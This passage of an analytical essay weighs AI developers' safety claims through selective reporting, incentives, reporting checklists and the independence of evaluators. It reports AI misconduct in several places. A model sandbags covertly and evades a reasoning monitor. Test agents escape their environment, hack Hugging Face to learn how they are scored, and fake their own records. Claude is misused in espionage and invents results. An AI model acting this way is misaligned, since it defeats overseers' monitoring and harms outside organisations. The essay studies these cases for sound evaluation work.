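Now suppose that the developer runs three independent tests of this kind and publishes one pass if it gets any, without mentioning the rest. A safe model fails all three with probability 0.1³, or 0.001, so the developer will have a pass to publish with probability 0.999. A dangerous model fails all three with probability 0.7³, or 0.343, so even then the developer will have a pass with probability 0.657. The reader should now put the probability of safety at

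0.999 ÷ (0.999 + 0.657) ≈ 0.60.

The published sentence is the same in both cases, and it is true in both. With more tests, it becomes almost worthless:

| Tests run, one pass published | Probability that the model is safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.51 |

If the developer had published all three results and all were passes, the probability of safety would be about 0.96. An honest developer's results are therefore much less convincing when readers cannot tell how many tests it ran.

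These figures depend on several assumptions:

- The starting odds are even. A reader who already put safety at 0.8 would move to 0.92 after one openly reported pass, and to 0.86 after a pass selected from three tests.
- The reader knows the pass rates. For real AI tests, nobody has good estimates of how often a dangerous model would pass.
- The tests are independent. If all three always gave the same result, running three would be no different from running one, and a pass would still be worth 0.75.
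- The developer reports the chosen result truthfully.
- The reader knows the developer's publishing rule and the number of tests. Suppose instead that the developer publishes every pass and hides every failure. A single pass from three tests then implies two hidden failures, and the probability of safety drops to about 0.06.

A published failure, by contrast, keeps its full weight as evidence even when the developer hides most failures, provided it publishes them at the same rate whether or not the model is dangerous. If a dangerous model fails with probability 0.7 and a safe one with probability 0.1, one openly reported failure raises the probability of danger from 0.5 to 0.7 ÷ 0.8, or 0.875. Publishing only one failure in five divides both 0.7 and 0.1 by five, so the result is still 0.875.

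That result depends on the developer publishing failures at the same rate whether the model is safe or dangerous. A developer might instead publish half of its failures when the model is safe, because it can explain them away, but only a tenth when the model is dangerous. A published failure would then put the probability of danger at only 0.58. A developer that wanted to seem alarming could run three tests and pick a failure to publish, which would put the probability at 0.78.

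Some evidence suggests that AI companies test selectively, though it concerns general ability more than safety. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) cites research in which companies tried several variants of a model on the same benchmark, or compared their own model with a competitor's outdated scores. It warns that the same could happen with safety tests. Readers of a system card usually can't find out how many tests the developer ran.

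### Reassurance and alarm

A drug company nearly always wants a trial to show that its drug works and does little harm. AI developers' interests are less consistent. A reassuring finding can help a developer sell a model, avoid regulation and save the cost of extra safeguards, while an alarming one can advertise how powerful the model is.

Several documents from 2026 support a reassuring view of AI risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates as "very low" the risk that the model will pursue goals its developers did not intend, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published less than a month later, reports "no new concerning alignment properties". Both statements may well be correct. But METR had already found Anthropic's evidence inadequate for one reassuring conclusion that year, and Zhu found that developers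 were more likely to announce a strengthened safety commitment than a weakened one.

OpenAI opens the Astra card with seven points about safety. Four report improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol and one describes new monitoring. On 9 September, six days after publication, OpenAI expanded the alignment section to explain that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Anyone who read the card before then saw a weaker version of this important caveat.

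OpenAI's publications about Astra also give cause for alarm. Before the launch, OpenAI described the model's dangerous cybersecurity abilities and said that only a group of testers would have access to the most advanced ones at first. In the card, OpenAI introduces Astra as the most capable model it has broadly deployed, and in the next sentence as its first to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This is a serious warning, but a security company could read it as a product description. In its launch post, OpenAI called Astra the best model for software engineering to date and quoted satisfied customers.

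Still, advertising is only a partial explanation. OpenAI reported that it had paused internal work that did not meet its new safeguards and was monitoring the model's use of tools at "significant compute cost". It also questioned one of its most impressive results, which a company interested only in looking powerful would have had little reason to do. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI wrote that the score might be inflated because Astra had seen old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and succeeded by recalling a different one.

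The likely direction of bias depends on the claim. Developers gain most from a model that is powerful and under control, so an assessor should expect them to overstate general ability and understate misbehaviour and weak safeguards. The direction is harder to predict for dangerous abilities. A high score on hacking can help sales because the skill has lawful buyers. No lawful buyer wants a model that is skilled at making biological weapons, although the same laboratory knowledge might appeal to drug companies.

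An admission against interest harms the party making it, so it is less likely to be self-serving. The Astra card contains a good example about sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberately wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

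This admission casts doubt on OpenAI's other tests, including those it used to conclude that Astra was below the highest danger level in biology. Publishing it had no obvious benefit for the company. The admission is limited in scope because Astra was following instructions, and OpenAI did not find it sandbagging without them.

Other admissions deserve less credit. The cybersecurity rating is somewhat less convincing because it also promotes the product. Anthropic's remark that Sonnet 5 carries more risk than its predecessors does the company little harm, because the overall rating is still "very low". An admission also counts for less when someone else could reveal the same thing. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra had become better at controlling what its written reasoning reveals, but it could hardly have kept this quiet for long, because the UK AI Security Institute had tested it too. The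 institute found that Astra followed an instruction about its reasoning in 93 per cent of samples, compared with 48 per cent for Sol.

A company may also admit a small fault so that readers trust the rest of the document. An assessor can guard against this by treating an admission as evidence only for the point it concedes. OpenAI's frankness about sandbagging, for example, is a reason to believe its claims about sandbagging, but not its claims about jailbreaks.

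### Developers' figures beside outsiders' figures

The direct way to look for bias is to compare a developer's score with someone else's. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, published two scores for Astra on launch day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing which information stays available to the model during a long task.

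OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates" the test, which is true of its 99.9 per cent score but not of the 62.7 per cent it scored on the standard harness. ARC Prize uses the lower score to compare models, because every model gets the same harness. The higher score is also true, and may be more useful for a risk assessment. Someone who wants to misuse a model will use the best software available, so an assessor who took the lower score as the model's limit would underestimate it. It would be a mistake, however, to attribute the whole gap between Astra's 99.9 per cent and a rival's score on the standard harness to the model.

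Competitors have the opposite interest, which is to understate a model's performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well models carry out tasks through a computer's command line, one of OpenAI's rivals published a score of 57.9 per cent for Astra. An independent run gave 60 per cent. The rival's lower figure fits its interest, but a difference of two points could easily be chance. A company that badly understated a competitor's score would also run a high risk of exposure, since anyone with access to the model could repeat the test. One close result does not show that rivals are reliable in general, but it suggests that their figures can be a useful check on a model that both the developer and the rival can use.

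In its April 2025 system card for o3, OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59 per cent on an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which models troubleshoot laboratory problems. The equal scores suggested no progress, but OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer. When SecureBio, the non-profit that developed the test, later asked them to identify every correct answer, which is much harder, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent.

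*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) reports these numbers and suggests that scores on the easier format may have reached their ceiling, hiding a real improvement. SecureBio published its recommended format after OpenAI's card, so the difference is not evidence of bad faith. OpenAI used the recommended format for Astra.

Even testers with no stake in the result have to make choices that affect the score. In June 2026 METR published three different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the runs, and did not consider the figures robust. One such choice is how to count cheating. A model might attempt 100 tasks of the same length, complete 40 honestly, fail 40, and pass 20 by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 60 per cent if it counts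 as success, and 50 per cent if the tester discards those runs. The same runs would therefore give a 50 per cent time horizon shorter than these tasks under the strictest rule and longer under the most generous one.

Refusals cause the same problem in the Astra card. One test has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge that bears on biological weapons. Astra scored 63 per cent (38 questions) when OpenAI counted refusals as wrong and 90 per cent when it counted them as right. That implies 16 refusals, and leaving them out would give 38 out of 44, or 86 per cent. OpenAI's threshold for concern was 80 per cent, so whether Astra exceeds it depends on how refusals are counted. OpenAI used the most cautious rule and treated Astra as over the threshold.

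OpenAI's results on the virology test agree fairly well with SecureBio's once both are scored the same way. OpenAI reported 55.8 per cent with refusals counted as wrong and 63.1 per cent with refusals counted as right, which implies about 60 per cent with refusals left out. SecureBio left them out and got 57.8 per cent from a version of Astra that it tested before release. A reader who compared 63.1 with 57.8 could have mistaken a difference in method for exaggeration by OpenAI.

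### What reporting standards expose

Comparisons like these are possible only when testers explain what they did. In August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a checklist for the chemical and biological tests in developers' reports. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups, covering the threat, the test's design and grading, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, its performance, a human or other baseline, and the interpretation of results. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so no single test has to meet all 28. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

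McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts, including some from AI companies. They let a developer withhold dangerous details if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and publishes that party's statement. But information has to be in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for an expert baseline that appears only in another paper.

Reed and colleagues applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report fully or partly satisfied 16 of the 23 criteria they compared, and none met the other seven. No company gave a sample question, a full account of how it tried to draw out the model's abilities, or a concrete description of the evidence that would have changed its conclusion.

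Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how dangerous it might be. Reed and colleagues filled this gap with human experts' scores from other publications. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison was uneven because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

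Reed, McCaslin and Righetti had all helped write STREAM, so they were testing the reports against their own idea of good practice. They reduced the risk of unfairness by having two people assess most reports independently, settling disagreements as a group and sending the results to the companies for comment. Three reports are too few to describe an industry, and they are more than a year old.

The more recent Astra card describes four tests that OpenAI used to decide whether Astra could give meaningful help to novices trying to create known biological threats. The table compares the card's account of these tests with some of STREAM's questions.

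| STREAM's question | What OpenAI reports about the four tests | Answered? |
|---|---|---|
| What ability and threat does the test address? | Practical laboratory skill, as a barrier for novices | Yes |
| What score would change the level of concern? | A threshold for each test, without saying whether OpenAI set it beforehand | Partly |
| Is there a sample question and answer? | None | No |
| How many questions are there? | 322, 108, 60 and 156 | Yes |
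| Who or what graded the open-ended answers? | Not stated for either open-ended test | No |
| How did safety training affect the scores? | Scores with refusals counted as wrong and as right | Yes |
| How did testers draw out the model's abilities? | A general remark about prompts and supporting software | No |
| How did human experts do? | Expert scores for all four, with the number of experts for three | Mostly |
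| What would have changed the conclusion? | No rule for how many thresholds a model must cross | Partly |

These answers follow STREAM's short questions, and someone applying the detailed rubric might grade a few differently. The card does well on the number of questions, expert scores and refusals. It lacks sample questions and details of how OpenAI drew out the model's abilities. Both were also missing from all three reports in 2025. The missing details about drawing out abilities matter more here, because a low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. Astra scored 41 per cent on one of the open-ended tests, below the threshold of 54, and a reader cannot tell whether better prompting would have raised the score to the threshold.

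McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to assess the reporting of tests, not their quality. A developer could therefore earn full marks for describing a worthless test in complete detail, though that detail would let a specialist see that it was worthless.

STREAM also barely covers who the testers were or who paid them. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a second checklist that covers who carried out an evaluation, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Testers would also explain their assumptions, limitations and reasons for their choices.

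Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, giving each item 0, 1 or 2 points for how fully the report covered it. The average was 1.25 for what the testers evaluated and 1.15 for how they evaluated it, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for the integrity of the process, which includes selection, payment and conflicts of interest. Only three reports scored any points on integrity, and those three mostly described contracts with people who had provided human baselines.

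All three came from developers. The seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and government institutes scored zero on integrity, although readers most need to judge the independence of outside evaluators. Reports earned points for disclosure rather than good conduct, so a zero does not mean that the evaluator had a conflict of interest. But readers could not tell from those seven reports whether the developer had paid for the work or had a say in what the evaluator published.

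Neither checklist can reveal a test that the developer left out. STREAM's criteria mostly apply to each test in a report, so they don't cover tests that are missing from it. OpenAI handled one version of this problem openly. When it replaced two of its tests for the highest level of biological danger with three new ones, it still published Astra's results on the old tests a final time. Astra was below the threshold on both, so OpenAI was not hiding an alarming score. It also explained that one of the old tests was flawed because some versions of the model had worked out how many correct answers to expect from the name of a variable in the test software.

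If OpenAI had dropped those tests without comment, its answers in the table would have been the same. Turner could count the missing antidepressant trials because the FDA had known about them before the results came in. AI developers could create a similar record by giving an outside body a dated list of planned safety tests and thresholds before running the tests, and then accounting in the system card for every test on the list. The list could stay confidential until release, and a company could still add or replace tests if it gave a reason. Readers would then know whether a reported pass was the only result or one of ten results.

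## Independence: when several reports count as one line of evidence

Even a complete list of a developer's safety tests would come from one company, so assessors look for other reports that agree with the developer's results. Agreement is strongest as evidence when the reports are independent, as the IPCC recognises in its guidance, but outside evaluators often depend on the developer for models, data and permission.

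Two pieces of evidence are independent if they share no cause of error, so a mistake in one gives no reason to expect the same mistake in the other. Organisational independence means instead that the people who produced the evidence do not work for the same body, answer to it or take its money. If two universities with no ties to a company each analyse a log file it gave them, and the file lacks a day of records, both will miss whatever happened that day. Many indirect records of the Atlantic circulation had a similar problem, because they shared one doubtful assumption. Conversely, two teams at one company could use different data and methods and make largely unrelated mistakes, although they would share an employer with an interest in the result.

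### The effective number of sources

Suppose that n reports estimate the same quantity, such as a model's success rate on a set of tasks. Each report has a random error with variance σ², and the errors of any two reports have a correlation of ρ. If ρ is 0 the errors are unrelated, and if it is 1 they are identical. The average of the reports then has the variance

(σ² ÷ n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The average of m fully independent reports would have a variance of σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reports that would be as informative as the n correlated ones:

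m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Six reports whose errors correlate at 0.6 provide as much evidence as 6 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.6) = 1.5 independent reports.

| Number of reports | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 1.09 |
| 20 | 4.17 | 1.61 | 1.10 |

As the number of reports grows, their combined worth approaches 1 ÷ ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.6, even a thousand reports are worth less than 1.67 independent ones. Five are worth 1.47, and a sixth like them adds only 0.03. An equally accurate report with unrelated errors would add a full 1, provided the reader gave it more weight than each of the others. Looking for one source of a different kind is therefore usually better than looking for several more of the same kind.

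The formula assumes that the reports are equally accurate, that every pair has the same correlation, and that the reader takes a simple average. It also assumes that errors fall on both sides of the true value. If all the evaluators leave out the same kind of failure, their average will be too favourable however many there are. The formula suits numerical estimates better than findings such as "the model is safe to release". Nobody has a good estimate of ρ for AI safety reports, so the 0.6 is only an illustration. In practice, an assessor has to ask what the reports have in common and which mistakes they could share as a result.

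### What AI reports have in common

Several links can give separate AI reports the same errors:

- Evaluators may use the same faulty benchmark, such as SWE-bench Verified.
- The developer may grant access to the model. It then chooses the version, the dates and the safeguards, and if the version differs from the one it releases, all the outside tests will describe the wrong model.
- The developer may supply the logs. Investigators will all miss an event that is absent from them.
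- The developer may review reports before publication. It could remove the same fact from each of them.
- Evaluators may depend on the same company or donor for money or computing, and so have reason to avoid the same conclusions.
- Staff may move between AI companies and evaluators, taking methods and assumptions with them. Elizabeth Barnes, who founded METR, had previously worked at OpenAI.
- Evaluators may use the same AI model to grade answers or read transcripts, and so repeat its mistakes.

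These links weaken the evidence in different ways. Missing logs can make a finding false without anyone intending it, while a shared donor is more likely to affect which questions people ask and how strongly they word the answers. A link through staff is the hardest to assess because former employees may also know where to look for problems.

### The terms on which evaluators work

Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. They recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard terms stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that people wait before moving between industry and auditing.

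METR, which publishes some of its funding and access terms, says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It does not take payment for assessing risks, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Barnes acknowledged that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave this free access as an example. The post also described METR as open to donations from some AI company employees, which the policy on METR's website rules out.

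METR had less freedom in its early work. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it asked people not to say that it had "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, because it had signed confidentiality agreements, had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies, and lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. Anyone who counted those exercises as outside confirmation of the companies' safety claims was treating them as something METR did not say they were.

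The British government funds the UK AI Security Institute, so the institute does not need developers' money, but it does need their agreement to test a model before release. When the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, set out its approach to testing in 2024, it said it would not certify any system as safe, which limits what a developer can claim from the institute's involvement. It also said it would keep details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests. This confidentiality makes it difficult for readers to tell whether the institute's tests share a weakness with the developer's.

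Apollo Research, a British evaluator that specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI models, had better access to OpenAI's models when it worked more closely with the company. When it tested o1 in 2024, it could not read the model's full hidden reasoning. It had that access for a 2025 study of covert behaviour, but it wrote the study jointly with OpenAI. Payment is harder to trace because Apollo's reports were among those in which Staufer and colleagues found no information about it.

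An evaluator's reliance on a developer matters more when no one else has evidence about the same event. Two cases of AI-driven hacking differ sharply in this respect.

### The espionage campaign in Anthropic's records

In November 2025 Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic had detected the activity in mid-September. It judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group, and estimated that Claude had carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, with people making a few important decisions.

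Anthropic also reported that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained login details that did not work. This admission makes the account somewhat more believable, because it does little to advertise the product.

Anthropic held almost all the evidence, including the attackers' accounts, their instructions and Claude's replies. The targets presumably had their own records, but Anthropic did not say who they were. It said it had notified the affected organisations and the authorities, so others may have been able to check parts of the story privately, but readers could not.

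Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, criticised the report for containing no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses and file fingerprints that let other defenders search for the same attacker. Others doubted that attackers could get so much more out of Claude than ordinary users did. Soon after publication, Anthropic also corrected its claim that the attackers made thousands of requests per second; it had meant thousands in total, often several per second.

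Anthropic could have had good reasons for withholding the traces. Publishing them might have shown the attackers what investigators knew, and the victims might have wanted privacy. But Anthropic could have let an outside investigator examine the traces and publish a short statement on whether they supported the main claims.

Some of those claims deserve more trust than others. Anthropic was well placed to know what its own model had done, but less so to know who was giving the instructions, because that depends on clues outside the conversations and on intelligence it did not publish. The 80 to 90 per cent figure depends on what Anthropic counted as tactical work, and another analyst with the same records might have counted differently.

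Newspapers around the world repeated the story, and an Anthropic employee described the campaign to a US congressional committee that December. This publicized the claims further but added no evidence. When every report repeats one company's account, ρ is 1 and the formula gives 1, however many reports there are.

The best later support is indirect. In July 2026, the victim of another intrusion found from its own evidence that AI agents had carried out a long, multi-step attack. This makes it more plausible that Claude could have done much of the work in 2025, although the agents in the later case used newer models. It cannot confirm who attacked the 30 organisations or how much the attackers left to Claude. An assessor could cite the 2025 case as Anthropic's report, and should keep the attribution to China separate from the claim that someone misused the model.

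### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The victim of the July 2026 intrusion was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an intruder had entered part of the company's production systems over a weekend. The company worked from more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the intrusion. It did not know which model the agents used.

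OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring software flagged activity in its research systems, but its staff had no reason yet to connect this with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face login credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had left on an outside account. The agents had been taking an internal test of hacking ability. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after its own investigation, and had found the same outside account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July.

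This match is the strongest evidence in the case because each company had found its part before the two exchanged findings. A shared mistake is very unlikely to have produced the same credentials and the same account in both investigations. The details of the exchange come from OpenAI, but Hugging Face later also attributed the intrusion to OpenAI's test.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised readers to treat OpenAI's first account as marketing until someone corroborated it, because an escape from a test also advertises a model's abilities. That was sensible advice about what had happened inside OpenAI, but Hugging Face had published its evidence of the intrusion five days before OpenAI said anything.

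Hugging Face then published a longer timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face reconstructed them from its platform's logs and from agents' logs it recovered from an outside machine the agents had used. It relied on OpenAI's public statement for how the agents first got out of OpenAI's test environment. The timeline is therefore independent of OpenAI for the events at Hugging Face, but not for what came before them.

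Two more reports appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's was 37 pages long, and one by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The METR and Redwood report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is on both organisations' websites, so a careless reader could count it twice.

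The two August reports also overlap. OpenAI (2026) announced in July that the outside assessment would inform its own report. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. OpenAI also hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings, but readers of OpenAI's report have only OpenAI's account of what the advisers confirmed.

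The table sorts the main findings by the evidence behind them.

| Finding | Could Hugging Face see it? | Did OpenAI's records show it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Yes | Yes |
| The intrusion ended on 13 July | Yes | Yes |
| The agents reached five customer datasets | Yes | Partly |
| The agents belonged to OpenAI | Partly, from the matching account, credentials and server name | Yes |
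| One internal research model made up about 95 per cent of the agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol the rest | No | Yes |
| About 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack | No | Yes |
| The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored | Only by inference from their actions | Yes, from their written reasoning |
| Some agents faked parts of their own records | No | Yes |
| OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test | No | Yes |

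The first two findings rest on two separate sets of records, and the finding about OpenAI's responsibility largely does too. The findings about the number of agents, their models and their reasoning rest only on OpenAI's data. Citing both August reports for one of these findings therefore provides two analyses but only one source of data.

A second analysis is still useful because it can correct mistakes in the first. For instance, OpenAI reports that an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while Wijk and colleagues mention two working ones. Both could be right if they counted different things, but the difference suggests that neither team simply copied the other.

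### What METR and Redwood could check

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI in three visits. They took no payment, but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 by their own estimate. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work, and it limited direct quotation of the agents' reasoning to 30 extracts. It also gave feedback on emphasis and tone, some of which the investigators accepted.

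They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI gave them the agents' messages and, at first, about 285 transcripts chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of that sample, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts selected by a simpler and broader search. Some of these were also in the first set, so they had about 1,300 in all.

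To see how much was missing, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the main message board. This was a good check for accidental gaps, but OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so it could not have revealed an agent that was missing from both. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed nothing to suggest otherwise.

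The agents were another possible cause of error. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, an agent had faked part of the record of its own actions. The investigators found only small tests, but they could not rule out better-hidden fakes. A successful fake would mislead OpenAI and METR equally, because both relied on the same transcripts.

There was too much text for three people to read in six days, so Wijk and colleagues had AI agents do much of the analysis. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 for its own analysis, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers, because commercial models had refused to process the attack data. The two analyses are therefore less likely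 to share a model's mistakes than if both had used Sol.

Hugging Face believed that the agents had tried to steal the test answers, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that many agents already thought their tasks were impossible and mainly wanted clues about how to fool the scoring program. The second view has better support, because Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. But it also depends on OpenAI's transcripts and on Sol's reading of them, so an assessor should trust it less than the finding that the intrusion took place.

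Some of the most important questions were outside the agreed scope. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, shortly before the investigation began, METR had argued that such inquiries should also look for the cause in the model's training and ask whether the developer's planned fixes would work. The agreement with OpenAI covered neither of these, nor the company's own response. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had linked suspicious activity to the hacking test on 27 June and had advised that the test need not stop. Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to check whether this admission against interest was complete.

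A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents. Wijk and colleagues were more positive, writing that OpenAI had been forthcoming and had set a strong precedent by bringing outsiders in early.

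Both views are partly right. OpenAI gave the investigators far more than most outsiders see, and they used it to publish unflattering findings. But they also wrote that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stood by their conclusions. Any evaluator who needs a company's permission for the next investigation will feel similar pressure, even if unpaid. A legal right of access would reduce that pressure.

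### When rivals test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed. They published their results in parallel on 27 August.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found that they were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted. On some tests of factual accuracy, the models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of questions, which reduced false answers but made them less useful. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse, but judged that o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models in most of its tests.

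The result for o3 is the most persuasive, because Anthropic was praising a competitor's product. Anthropic's finding about misuse fits its commercial interest, so it needs more support. The same applies to OpenAI's remarks on Claude's refusals, although people can check those fairly easily by asking a public model the same questions.

A developer and its rival have opposing interests, so the truth about the developer's model's safety probably lies between their figures, and the gap gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. Close agreement between the two companies would be more convincing than agreement between two teams at the developer.

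But OpenAI's and Anthropic's evaluations of each other were only partly independent. Each company needed the other's permission to relax the safeguards, and each knew that the other was about to publish a report on its models, which gave both a reason to be polite. Several of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and the companies train and test their models in similar ways, so they may overlook the same dangers. Anthropic also used Claude models to run some of its automated tests, so any bias in Claude's judgments could have affected the comparison.

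Rivals also have a common interest in the reputation of their industry. If both underestimate a danger that every large model shares, their tests will agree and both will be wrong. A rival's test is a good second source for a claim that one model is safer than another, but an assessor would still want evidence from someone who does not sell large models to support a claim that they are safe in general.

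## Verification: what outsiders must be able to check

Drug regulation shows that a company's own data can support firm findings, even when the company controls much of the evidence. Pharmaceutical companies design, pay for and run most trials of new medicines. The FDA seldom runs any itself, yet it concludes with confidence that one drug works and another does not. Drug companies have as much at stake in the results as AI developers do, but the FDA can check far more of their work than outsiders can check of AI developers' work.

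### How the FDA checks a company's trial

Before a company first gives a new drug to people in the United States, it must send the FDA its plan and wait 30 days for objections. For most trials after the earliest stage, it must also register the trial publicly on ClinicalTrials.gov within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. Public registration makes it hard to run five trials and mention only one.

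In the plan, the company names a primary endpoint, the main outcome that decides whether the trial succeeds, such as deaths within a year. Suppose a useless drug has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to work on any one outcome. If the company measures 20 unrelated outcomes, the chance that the drug appears to work on at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, and the company could then pick the best result. If it has named its endpoint in advance, the FDA will notice the switch.

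After a drug trial, the company gives the FDA data on each patient as well as the averages. The agency's statisticians can rerun the analysis and see, for example, whether the company left out patients who did badly. Inspectors also visit some of the clinics and compare the company's data with the original medical notes. In 2002 they visited a doctor in Alabama who had enrolled about 400 patients in a trial of the antibiotic Ketek, and found signs of fabrication. A court later sentenced her to 57 months in prison.

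Such visits are rare. The US health department's inspector general estimated in 2007 that the FDA had inspected about 1 per cent of trial sites over the previous few years. But a doctor tempted to invent patients cannot rule out a visit. If the fraud is found, the FDA can reject the data and bar the doctor from future trials, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges.

The FDA also publishes its reviewers' reports on the drugs it approves, so outside scientists who never see the raw data can still read an analysis of it by people with no stake in the drug.

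### Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories

Regulators adopted some of these checks after trusting reports that turned out to be false. Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories ran animal tests of drugs, pesticides and other chemicals for the companies that made them. By the 1970s it was one of the largest laboratories of its kind in the United States, and regulators had relied on its reports to approve many products.

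In 1976 Adrian Gross, a pathologist at the FDA, noticed results that looked implausible in one of the laboratory's rat studies, on the arthritis drug naproxen. Investigators then found that staff had replaced dead animals without recording it and had reported observations that nobody had made. In one room, which employees called the Swamp, a faulty watering system had soaked the cages and killed many animals. Some records carried the abbreviation TBD, for "too badly decomposed". Regulators rechecked the laboratory's studies and found most of them invalid. In 1983 a jury convicted three of its former managers of fraud.

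The written reports looked normal, so a referee would probably have passed them. The evidence of fraud was in the animal rooms and notebooks. Industrial Bio-Test was a third party, but it depended on the manufacturers for its income.

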